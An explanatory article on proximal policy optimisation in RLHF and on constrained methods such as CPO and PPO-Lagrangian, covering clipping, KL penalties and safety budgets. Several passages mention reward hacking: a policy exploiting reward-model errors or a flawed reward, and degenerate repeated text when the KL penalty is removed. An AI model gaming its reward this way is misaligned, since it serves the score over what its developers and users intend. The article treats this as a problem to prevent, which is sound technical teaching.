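# Proximal policy optimisation in RLHF, compared with constrained methods such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian

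## What are rewards, costs and safety budgets in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to make high numbers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. OpenAI used it to train a system that mastered the video game Dota 2, and it later became the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). PPO limits how far the program changes in each round of training, but not how much harm the program does. Constrained methods measure unwanted behaviour separately and aim to keep its average below a stated limit. The two that researchers most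 often compare with PPO are constrained policy optimisation (CPO), also from 2017, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a self-adjusting penalty to PPO.

### Policies, returns and advantages

A small wheeled robot and a chatbot that answers questions serve as examples in this section. The robot must drive to a series of goal positions on a floor with danger areas. It comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built for testing constrained methods.

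At each moment the learner is in a *state* and takes an *action*. The robot's state is what its sensors report, such as its speed and the direction of nearby objects, and its actions are motor commands. The chatbot's state is the user's prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. A *trajectory* is the whole run of states and actions from start to finish: one drive for the robot, one complete answer for the chatbot. (Many RLHF programs treat the whole answer as a single action, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, but the token-by-token view is the one PPO needs.)

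Rewards can come at any step of a trajectory. The robot gets a small reward for each move towards its goal and a larger one for reaching it, while the chatbot usually gets a single score at the end of its answer. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 so that they count for less. RLHF normally sets γ to 1 because the answer matters as a whole. The *value function* V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s, and J(π) is its expected return overall, averaged over starting states and the policy's random choices.

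The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's expected result from the same state. If the robot can expect a return of 10 from where it stands, and turning left leads on average to 12, then turning left has an advantage of +2. Training uses advantages through the policy gradient, the formula for the direction in which to change θ so that J goes up:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

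The second factor is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely. The advantage A sets the sign and size of this change, so actions that do better than expected become more probable and those that do worse become less probable. The expectation is an average over trajectories that the current policy produced. Replacing A with the raw return would give the same gradient on average, but Lambert explains that subtracting the expected value removes much of the noise. PPO estimates that expected value with a second network, the critic.

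The formula holds only for the policy that collected the data. Once θ changes, the old trajectories no longer come from the current policy, and a large update based on them can make the policy much worse. Much of the design of PPO and CPO addresses this problem.

One more quantity is needed, a measure of how much two policies differ. The KL divergence between probability distributions P and Q is

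$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose an original chatbot gives each of two tokens a probability of one half, and a retrained version gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new version from the old is about 0.37. Swap P and Q and it comes to about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people in the field often speak of it as one.

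### Where a chatbot's reward comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns one. In the recipe that became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on written examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), about 10,000 of them in Lambert's outline. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to give the preferred answer the higher score. People find comparisons easier to give than marks on an absolute scale, and give them more consistently, according to Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Finally, developers run reinforcement learning, usually with PPO in the early systems. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the policy gradient adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.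 Leading developers now run many rounds of training with several methods, but most research comparing PPO with constrained methods in language models still uses these three stages.

### Adding a cost and a budget

In ordinary reinforcement learning everything the designer cares about has to go into the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second signal, the *cost*, which measures unwanted behaviour. Ray and colleagues used the simplest kind in Safety Gym: the cost is 1 at any time step when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger area or knocking a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. Write J_R(π) for the expected return in reward and J_C(π) for the expected total of cost. The problem is then

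$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where d is the *safety budget*, a number that people choose. With d = 10 the robot may spend ten time steps per drive, on average, doing something unsafe. A CMDP can hold several costs with a budget for each, though Ray and colleagues merged theirs into one.

An exercise in Bista's textbook compares two policies under a cost budget of 8. The first earns a return of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first policy is better because its return is higher. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), it is ruled out because its cost exceeds the budget, however high its return.

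Cost has its own value function and advantage, which a second critic can estimate. They are calculated in the same way as for reward, but a positive cost advantage means that an action is more harmful than the policy's average from that state, so training should make it less likely. The budget limits expected cost, which is a weaker requirement than safety at every time step, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes.

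### Why keep safety out of the reward?

An alternative is to use a *fixed penalty*, multiplying the cost by a constant weight and subtracting the result from the reward. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this.

The more persuasive one is that nobody can work out the right weight from the safety requirement before training. With the two policies above, a fixed penalty picks the safer one only if the weight exceeds 20/7, or about 2.86. A designer couldn't derive that number from the budget of 8, because it depends on how much reward each policy earns. A weight that is too low lets the robot learn unsafe behaviour, and one that is too high may stop it learning anything, because standing still is the safest thing to do. Designers therefore find the weight by trial and error, training again after each guess. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which urges deep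 learning researchers to use constraints, gives an example from outside reinforcement learning. Finding a penalty that left a classifier with about half its parameters took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can do the job in one.

Their other reason is that a fixed trade-off does nothing to ensure safety *during* training, even if it ends in a safe policy. That matters for a robot learning in a real building. But Ray and colleagues acknowledge that writing the problem as a CMDP does not ensure safety during training either, because a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how to stay among them while learning. Safety during training also matters less for a chatbot whose bad answers in training go to a reward model rather than a user.

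Ramirez and colleagues also argue that budgets make developers more accountable. A budget is a claim about the finished system that is either true or false, so outsiders can check it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. In their example, developers who want no unsafe responses from a language model end up with a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, and never state that trade. The argument is strongest when the cost has a plain unit, like the robot's unsafe time steps. If the cost is a score from a learned model, an outsider can't learn much from a budget of 0.5 until someone has worked out what answers with that score look like.

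A budget isn't right for everything. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences, where less is better and there is no natural threshold. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually do have a threshold, past which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

Another objection is that, even if all this is true, constrained methods only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its users intend, and a classic way to fail is to write a reward that looks correct but is not. A CMDP needs both a reward and a cost, and people can get the cost wrong too. Ray and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2019, and it is still relevant. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes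 that it is hard to list every constraint for some applications. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still exploit a flawed reward.

Ray and colleagues reply that the methods for learning a reward from human judgements work just as well for learning a cost, so using constraints does not compete with alignment research. They conjecture that separating what to do from what not to do makes learning easier, and that the prohibitions should carry over between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

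Later work on robots partly supports the conjecture about reuse. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned from demonstrations to avoid a group of cups, and the researchers reused the learned constraint with new starting points and goals. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found that the learned constraint depends on the vehicle. Given demonstrations of a car driving safely through a forest, an algorithm that infers constraints learns all the positions and speeds from which that car can no longer avoid a tree, a larger set than the locations of the trees themselves. The constraint can be reused for a new destination, but a vehicle with weaker brakes would need a different one. Both results concern constraints inferred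 from safe demonstrations, and a cost model trained on people's labels of harmful answers might behave differently.

A safety budget offers no protection against a harm that the cost function doesn't measure. That is a poor reason to prefer a fixed penalty, though, because a fixed penalty needs the same cost function.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

Papers on PPO, RLHF and constrained methods all speak of keeping a policy within bounds, and they mean different things by it.

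PPO limits the size of each update. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its value under the policy that collected the latest data. That policy is replaced every round, so many small updates can still add up to a very large change.

RLHF also discourages *total drift* from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the chatbot usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. It subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the chatbot and this copy. Because the copy is frozen, the penalty reflects all the drift since it was taken. The penalty is meant to stop the chatbot from exploiting errors in the reward model. Lambert writes that without it, training can end in repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense.

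Constrained methods limit *harmful behaviour*, as the cost measures it.

Bista calls the KL penalty "the trust region of RLHF", but the term usually means the set of policies close enough to the current one for local estimates to be reliable, which limits the size of each update. CPO uses KL divergence for this purpose and measures it from the latest policy, whereas the RLHF penalty measures it from a frozen copy of the starting policy.

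| Training method | Size of one update | Drift from a reference model | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | limited | free | free |
| PPO in RLHF | limited | penalised | free |
| CPO or PPO-Lagrangian on a robot | limited | free | budgeted |
| PPO-Lagrangian in RLHF | limited | penalised | budgeted |

A chatbot can become much more dangerous while drifting very little, on average, from the reference model. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous, and the reference model complies with 1% of those requests. A second chatbot complies with all of them, in the same words the reference model uses when it complies, and otherwise behaves identically. Its KL divergence on the dangerous prompts is the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, but the average over all prompts is less than 0.005, so a drift penalty would barely increase. The reward model might give the dangerous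 answers lower scores, since the people who compared answers may have marked them down, but it combines safety and helpfulness in a single score, so a helpful enough answer can still score well. A separate cost would reflect the hundredfold rise in compliance with dangerous requests, though whether it exceeded the budget would depend on the developers' choice of d.

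## How does PPO limit each policy update?

PPO collects a batch of trajectories, uses it to update the policy many times, then discards the batch and collects another. Reusing the data reduces sampling, which is slow for a robot and takes a lot of computation for a chatbot. After the first update, the data comes from an outdated policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient objective often change the policy enough to ruin it. PPO therefore needs a correction for old data and a limit on how far to rely on that correction.

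### The probability ratio

The correction multiplies each sampled action's advantage by its probability ratio,

$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. Suppose the old chatbot gives each of two tokens a probability of one half, their advantages are +1 and −1, and an adjustment moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The new policy's average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The old batch contains both tokens equally often, so its plain average is 0. Weighting the tokens by their ratios, 1.8 and 0.2, gives ½ × 1.8 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.8, the right answer with no new sampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

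The ratio corrects for the choice of actions but not for the states they lead to. If the new chatbot opens its answers differently, it reaches half-written answers that the old one never produced, and the batch holds no data about them. The corrected estimate of the new policy's return, known as the surrogate objective, is therefore an approximation:

$$L(\theta)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t(\theta)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

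The surrogate objective has the same value and gradient as the true return at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the return. The gradient does not determine how small the step must be.

### Trust region policy optimisation

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, answered that question with a bound on the error. They proved that the new policy's return is at least

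$$L(\theta)-C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where A_max is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. At the old policy the bound equals the true return, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than the old one. Unfortunately C is enormous. With γ = 0.99 it is 39,600 times A_max, and a KL divergence of only 0.001 would subtract about 40 times the largest advantage. Training on the bound itself would hardly move the policy.

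The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate objective while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy, averaged over the states in the batch, below a small number δ. It uses the average rather than the maximum because a separate limit for every state would be unworkable, but this loses the formal guarantee. Another reason to prefer a limit, given in the 2017 PPO paper, is that no single penalty weight works well across problems, or even throughout training on one problem. People who prefer safety budgets to fixed penalties on cost make much the same argument.

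The limit is expensive to enforce. TRPO approximates the surrogate objective by a straight line with gradient g, and the KL divergence by the quadratic ½(θ − θ_old)ᵀH(θ − θ_old). The best step under these approximations is

$$\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g$$

The matrix H, called the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each pair of parameters affects the policy's probabilities. Computing with H is second-order, meaning that it uses curvature as well as slope. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 10,000 parameters needs 100 million entries. TRPO avoids writing H out by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g from products of H with single vectors. Because both approximations can be wrong, the step may break the real KL limit or fail to improve the surrogate objective, as *The Definitive Guide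 to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. TRPO therefore shortens the step until it stays within the limit and improves the objective.

Schulman and colleagues wanted reliability similar to TRPO's from ordinary gradient steps. They found TRPO hard to combine with common network designs, such as those that use dropout (switching off random units during training) or share parameters between the policy and critic. CPO keeps TRPO's trust-region method and adds a second limit, on cost.

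### The clipped objective

For a single sampled action, the surrogate objective is r·A. If A is positive, the objective increases with r, so training would push the action's probability as high as it could based on one noisy estimate. PPO caps the gain by replacing r with clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε), the number nearest to r in the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. With the common choice ε = 0.2, this range is 0.8 to 1.2.

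Clipping alone goes too far, because it makes the objective flat on both sides of the range. A good action may have become *less* likely, perhaps because updates for other actions dragged it down, and it would then lose the gradient that could restore it. PPO avoids this by taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)A_t,\;\text{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

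For a positive advantage this comes to A·min(r, 1+ε), and for a negative one to A·max(r, 1−ε). Four cases with ε = 0.2 cover everything that can happen outside the range:

| Ratio r | Advantage A | r·A | clip(r)·A | Smaller value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes, raises r |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | yes, lowers r |
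| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

The gradient is zero when the policy has moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours, but not when it has moved in the wrong direction. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested PPO without the minimum in its objective, and it failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

On the first gradient step of each round, every ratio is exactly 1, so PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can affect the update only from the second step on.

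### The training loop

Each round begins with several copies of the current policy acting in parallel for a fixed number of steps. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used eight copies for 256 steps each in its robot experiments, which gives 2,048 actions. The program stores the probability that the policy gave each action, because that probability is the denominator of the action's ratio.

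Next, the critic's predictions turn the rewards into advantages. The starting point is the surprise at each step, which compares the critic's prediction with what it predicts one step later:

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here R_t is the reward at step t. The surprise is already a rough estimate of the action's advantage. It has little noise, because it involves only one step, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. The opposite approach is to add up all the later rewards and subtract V(s_t). On average that gives the right gradient however bad the critic is, but it picks up the randomness of everything that happens afterwards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a blend, generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

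$$\hat{A}_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda_{\text{GAE}}\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda_{\text{GAE}})^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The setting λ_GAE lies between 0 and 1. (Papers write it as plain λ, which is also the symbol for a Lagrange multiplier, an unrelated quantity.)

Suppose the robot turns left and the critic's prediction of its return rises from 10 to 12, then falls to 11 and to 10 over the next two steps, after which the critic is exactly right. With no rewards in those steps and γ = 1, the surprises are +2, −1 and −1. Setting λ_GAE to 0 counts only the first surprise and gives the turn an advantage of +2. Setting it to 1 counts all three equally and gives 0, which matches the actual outcome. At 0.95, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a common starting point, the estimate is about 0.15. Lowering λ_GAE distorts the gradient only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate,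 whereas lowering γ distorts it even with a perfect critic. Schulman and colleagues suggest this is why the best λ_GAE in their experiments was much lower than the best γ.

PPO then shuffles the batch, splits it into smaller groups and takes a gradient step on each, passing over the whole batch several times (ten in the robot experiments by Xie and colleagues). The full objective has three parts:

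$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-c_1\big(V(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

The squared term is the value loss, which trains the critic to predict returns more accurately. S is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions. Adding it as a bonus discourages the policy from settling on one action before it has tried the others. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight these two terms. After the last pass, the new policy becomes π_old and the next round starts with fresh data.

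### The adaptive KL penalty

The 2017 paper also describes a version of PPO without clipping. It penalises the surrogate objective by β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and adjusts β after every round. It doubles β if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target value, and halves β if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. PPO-Lagrangian also adjusts the weight of a penalty during training, but its penalty is on cost. This KL penalty is separate from the one that RLHF applies for drift from the reference model.

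Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with a million time steps of training and three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
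| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The policy update clearly needs some limit, although the negative score comes from a single task on which the unlimited version did far worse than random. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. Clipping scored highest with ε = 0.2, but with ε = 0.3 it scored below the best adaptive penalty, and there were only three runs per task. Adapting β also raised the score only slightly, from 0.72 with the best fixed value to 0.74.

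Clipping nevertheless became the default, and many papers now say "PPO" without mentioning the version that uses a KL penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) argues that researchers dismissed the KL penalty too soon. Standard robot policies sample each motor command from a Gaussian distribution. In the paper's experiments with Beta distributions, which cover only a bounded range of commands, PPO with a KL penalty matched or outperformed clipped PPO on most tasks.

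They also built a small problem on which clipping does badly. The policy chooses among 100 actions: half give no reward, almost all the rest give about 0.5, and one gives 1. Clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half the runs, while PPO with a KL penalty found the best action every time. If a batch misses the best action, clipped PPO raises the probability of the mediocre ones as far as the clipping range allows, which makes the best one less likely to appear in the next batch. With 1,000 actions both versions usually failed, but the KL version succeeded in around 30% of runs and clipping in fewer than 10%. A chatbot chooses among far more tokens, but it starts from a pretrained policy that already favours sensible ones, so the result applies to it only loosely.

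### What clipping does not guarantee

An action's probability ratio can leave the clipping range, and only then does clipping remove the incentive to move it further. Hsu and colleagues point out that nothing bounds the size of the step that takes the ratio outside. Once it is outside, the action contributes no gradient to bring it back, whereas a KL penalty produces a stronger corrective gradient the further the policy moves away.

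A ratio can also keep growing after its own gradient has vanished. Because all actions share the same network, a step that makes one response more likely usually changes the probabilities of similar responses. Wang and colleagues proved that a small step pushes a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient from the rest of the batch points in that direction. In a million samples from their test tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry part of earlier steps into later ones, can also push a clipped ratio further out.

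In their measurements with ε = 0.2, which puts the upper end of the range at 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task. On three of the six tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the range at the end of a round.

Even when the ratio stays within the range, the KL divergence is not bounded, because the ratio covers only the sampled action. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5999 and 0.0001 leaves that token's ratio at 1, but its KL divergence from the old policy is about 2.2. Moving the last probability closer to zero raises the divergence without limit. For comparison, one ordinary PPO update plotted in the 2017 paper had a divergence of about 0.02.

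Xie and colleagues answer that this proof covers one data point, whereas a large batch contains many different actions. If the ratios stayed close to 1 on average over a large enough batch, this would limit the total variation distance, another measure of difference equal to half the total change in probability. Their experiments show that clipping often fails to keep the ratios close to 1 even on average.

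Clipping is still useful. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping altogether, the ratios grew much larger and PPO failed on all tasks. They contrasted this with a 2018 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which had credited PPO's performance to its many small implementation tricks rather than to clipping. The two findings are compatible because PPO fails if either the tricks or the clipping is removed.

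Clipping also has a theoretical defence from Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024). In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, they accept that clipping defines no formal trust region, but note that it satisfies the conditions of mirror learning, a theory that guarantees steady improvement. The guarantee assumes that every round finds the exact maximum of its objective. In practice, PPO takes a limited number of noisy steps towards that maximum, and the ratios leave the clipping range during those steps.

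### Replacements for clipping

Wang and colleagues proposed two changes. One, called rollback, reverses the slope of the objective outside the range, so that the gradient pushes the ratio back towards it. The other uses the KL divergence instead of the ratio to determine when to restrict the update. Their combined method, Truly PPO, subtracts a KL penalty only when the divergence in a state exceeds a threshold and the sampled action's probability has either risen with a positive advantage or fallen with a negative one. Over ten runs per task, it achieved higher average rewards than PPO on five of the six robot tasks, including about 25% more on Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and 15% more on Hopper (a one-legged jumper), but did slightly worse on Swimmer.

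Tan and colleagues kept the clipping but added a step at the end of each round. They treated the total change in the parameters as a single step and multiplied it by a constant before collecting new data. In ordinary PPO, a larger step requires a larger ε, which makes the direction of the step less reliable. The multiplier adjusts the length of the step separately, so ε can stay moderate. Compared with a PPO baseline that they had tuned with 38,400 training runs, this improved scores by 5% to 10% on two suites of tasks but did not improve them on a third.

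Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), by Xie and colleagues, replaces the clipped objective with a smooth one:

$$r_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t-1)^2$$

The slope of SPO's objective with respect to r is A − |A|(r − 1)/ε, which is zero at r = 1+ε when A is positive and at r = 1−ε when A is negative. The objective therefore peaks at the edge of PPO's range, and its gradient always moves r towards that edge. When r = 1.3, A = +1 and ε = 0.2, PPO's clipped objective has no gradient, while SPO's has a slope of −0.5, which brings r back down.

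Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six robot tasks and recorded the largest average distance of the probability ratios from 1 in any batch. With three-layer policy networks, PPO had higher returns on three tasks and SPO on the other three. With seven layers, PPO's largest average distance ranged from 113 to 4,019 and its returns fell on every task. SPO kept the distance below 0.2 and had higher returns than PPO on all six. However, they did not retune PPO for the deeper networks, and a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the drops in its returns.

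*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models in a method called CFPO. The paper compares CFPO with GRPO and RLOO, two relatives of PPO that keep the clipped objective but replace the critic with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt.

The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varied how many times they reused each batch. With two or four uses, GRPO and CFPO reached similar accuracy on the harder MATH500 test, but CFPO often did worse on the school-level problems of GSM8K. The researchers attribute this to weaker instruction-following, since the CFPO models more often left answers unfinished or switched to another language. With more reuse, GRPO broke down first. After training with 16 uses, a 7-billion-parameter model that already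 followed instructions scored 8% on MATH500 under GRPO and 76% under CFPO. But when training started from the base model of the same size, CFPO's score fell from 72% with eight uses to 21% with 16.

They also ran RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the objective:

| Test | Before RLHF | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
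| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The raw win rates are close, but much of RLOO's gain came from longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. CFPO kept answer length steady and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. This may be partly because CFPO took smaller steps, and RLOO might also have preserved more with a lower learning rate. Both methods used the default settings of software built around clipping. Çağatan and colleagues did not compare CFPO with PPO that has a critic, and they leave open whether CFPO's conservative updates would become a handicap in longer training of larger models.

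## How is PPO used to train a language model from human feedback?

When PPO trains a chatbot, each token is an action. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in the 2019 experiments described below, had 50,257 tokens to choose from at every step. The next state is always the old text with the chosen token added, so an action's result is predictable, unlike in robotics, where wheels may slip. The reward is harder to handle because PPO has to estimate which of perhaps several hundred tokens helped from a single score for the whole response.

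### One training step

PPO needs four networks, each usually a large language model:

| Network | Starting point | Changes during PPO? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | model after supervised fine-tuning | yes | responses, with a probability for each token |
| Reference model | the same model | no | its own probabilities for those tokens |
| Reward model | trained earlier on human comparisons | no | one score per finished response |
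| Critic | often a copy of the reward model | yes | expected future reward at each token |

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. In each round, the policy generated responses to 512 prompts. The reward model scored the responses, and the reference model computed the probability of each token in them. The program combined these into a reward for each token, then used the critic's predictions to compute advantages from the rewards by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It split the batch into eight groups of 64 responses and took one gradient step on each. Clipping, with ε = 0.2, could affect only the last seven steps, because the policy had not yet changed when the first was computed.

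The program made only one pass over each batch. The policy generated 256,000 responses in 500 rounds of training, or about eight for each of the roughly 31,000 different prompts.

### The reward for each token

The KL penalty enters as a small charge or bonus at every token, and the reward model's score arrives at the last one:

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}\text{score} & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

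Here π is the policy that wrote the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy replies "That sounds wonderful" and then ends its answer, the score is 1.0, and β is 0.1. With invented log-probabilities, the calculation is:

| Token | log π | log π_ref | Difference | Reward | Return from here | Critic | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
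| sounds | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| wonderful | −0.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| end of answer | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The return adds up the rewards from that token on, and the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction. (This is GAE with γ and λ_GAE both set to 1.)

The policy is far more likely than the reference model to write "wonderful", which lowers the reward by 0.20. It is slightly less likely to write "sounds", which raises the reward by 0.02. A single token can raise the reward this way, but the average difference over everything the policy might write is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The four differences add up to 2.8, so the penalty on the whole response is 0.28 and the total reward is 0.72.

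All four advantages are positive, so PPO makes every token more likely, including "wonderful", despite its penalty. If the score had been 0.7, all four advantages would have been negative.

### Why clipping and the KL penalty are both needed

Clipping can't replace the KL penalty, because it compares the policy only with the version from the start of the current round, not with the original model. A token with a probability of one in a million could become almost certain in about 76 rounds without its probability ratio ever exceeding 1.2 in any round, and InstructGPT's training had 500 rounds.

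The KL penalty can't replace clipping, because the program computes the rewards, including this penalty, before the gradient steps start and keeps them fixed during those steps. If a step ruins the policy, the penalty doesn't increase until the policy generates the next batch.

Clipping limits each update, which makes the KL divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The divergence still grew in their experiments, roughly with the square of the number of steps when they used no KL penalty.

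### Fixed penalties and KL targets

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give a formula for the policy that would do best under a fixed β. For a prompt x and a response y with score r(x, y), it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response scores 0.5 higher than another, perfect training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in its favour by e⁵, or about 148. With β = 0.5, the factor is 2.7. β therefore sets how much extra score the policy must gain to justify a given departure from the reference model.

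A price does not determine how far the policy will move. That also depends on how much the scores vary and how close training gets to the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

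$$e_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The formula caps this at 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can rise in one batch. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 batches. This limit keeps one noisy measurement from disrupting the run.

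When the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy can drift further. This penalty controls the total change since training began, unlike the adaptive KL penalty in the original PPO paper.

### The 2019 experiments

Ziegler and colleagues used this method to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book. People chose the happiest of four continuations in the first task and the most vividly descriptive in the second. The researchers aimed for a KL divergence of 10 in the first task and 6 in the second. After training on only 5,000 of these judgements, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases.

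The penalty was essential. When the researchers removed it and trained a model to score highly on an automatic sentiment classifier, one continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

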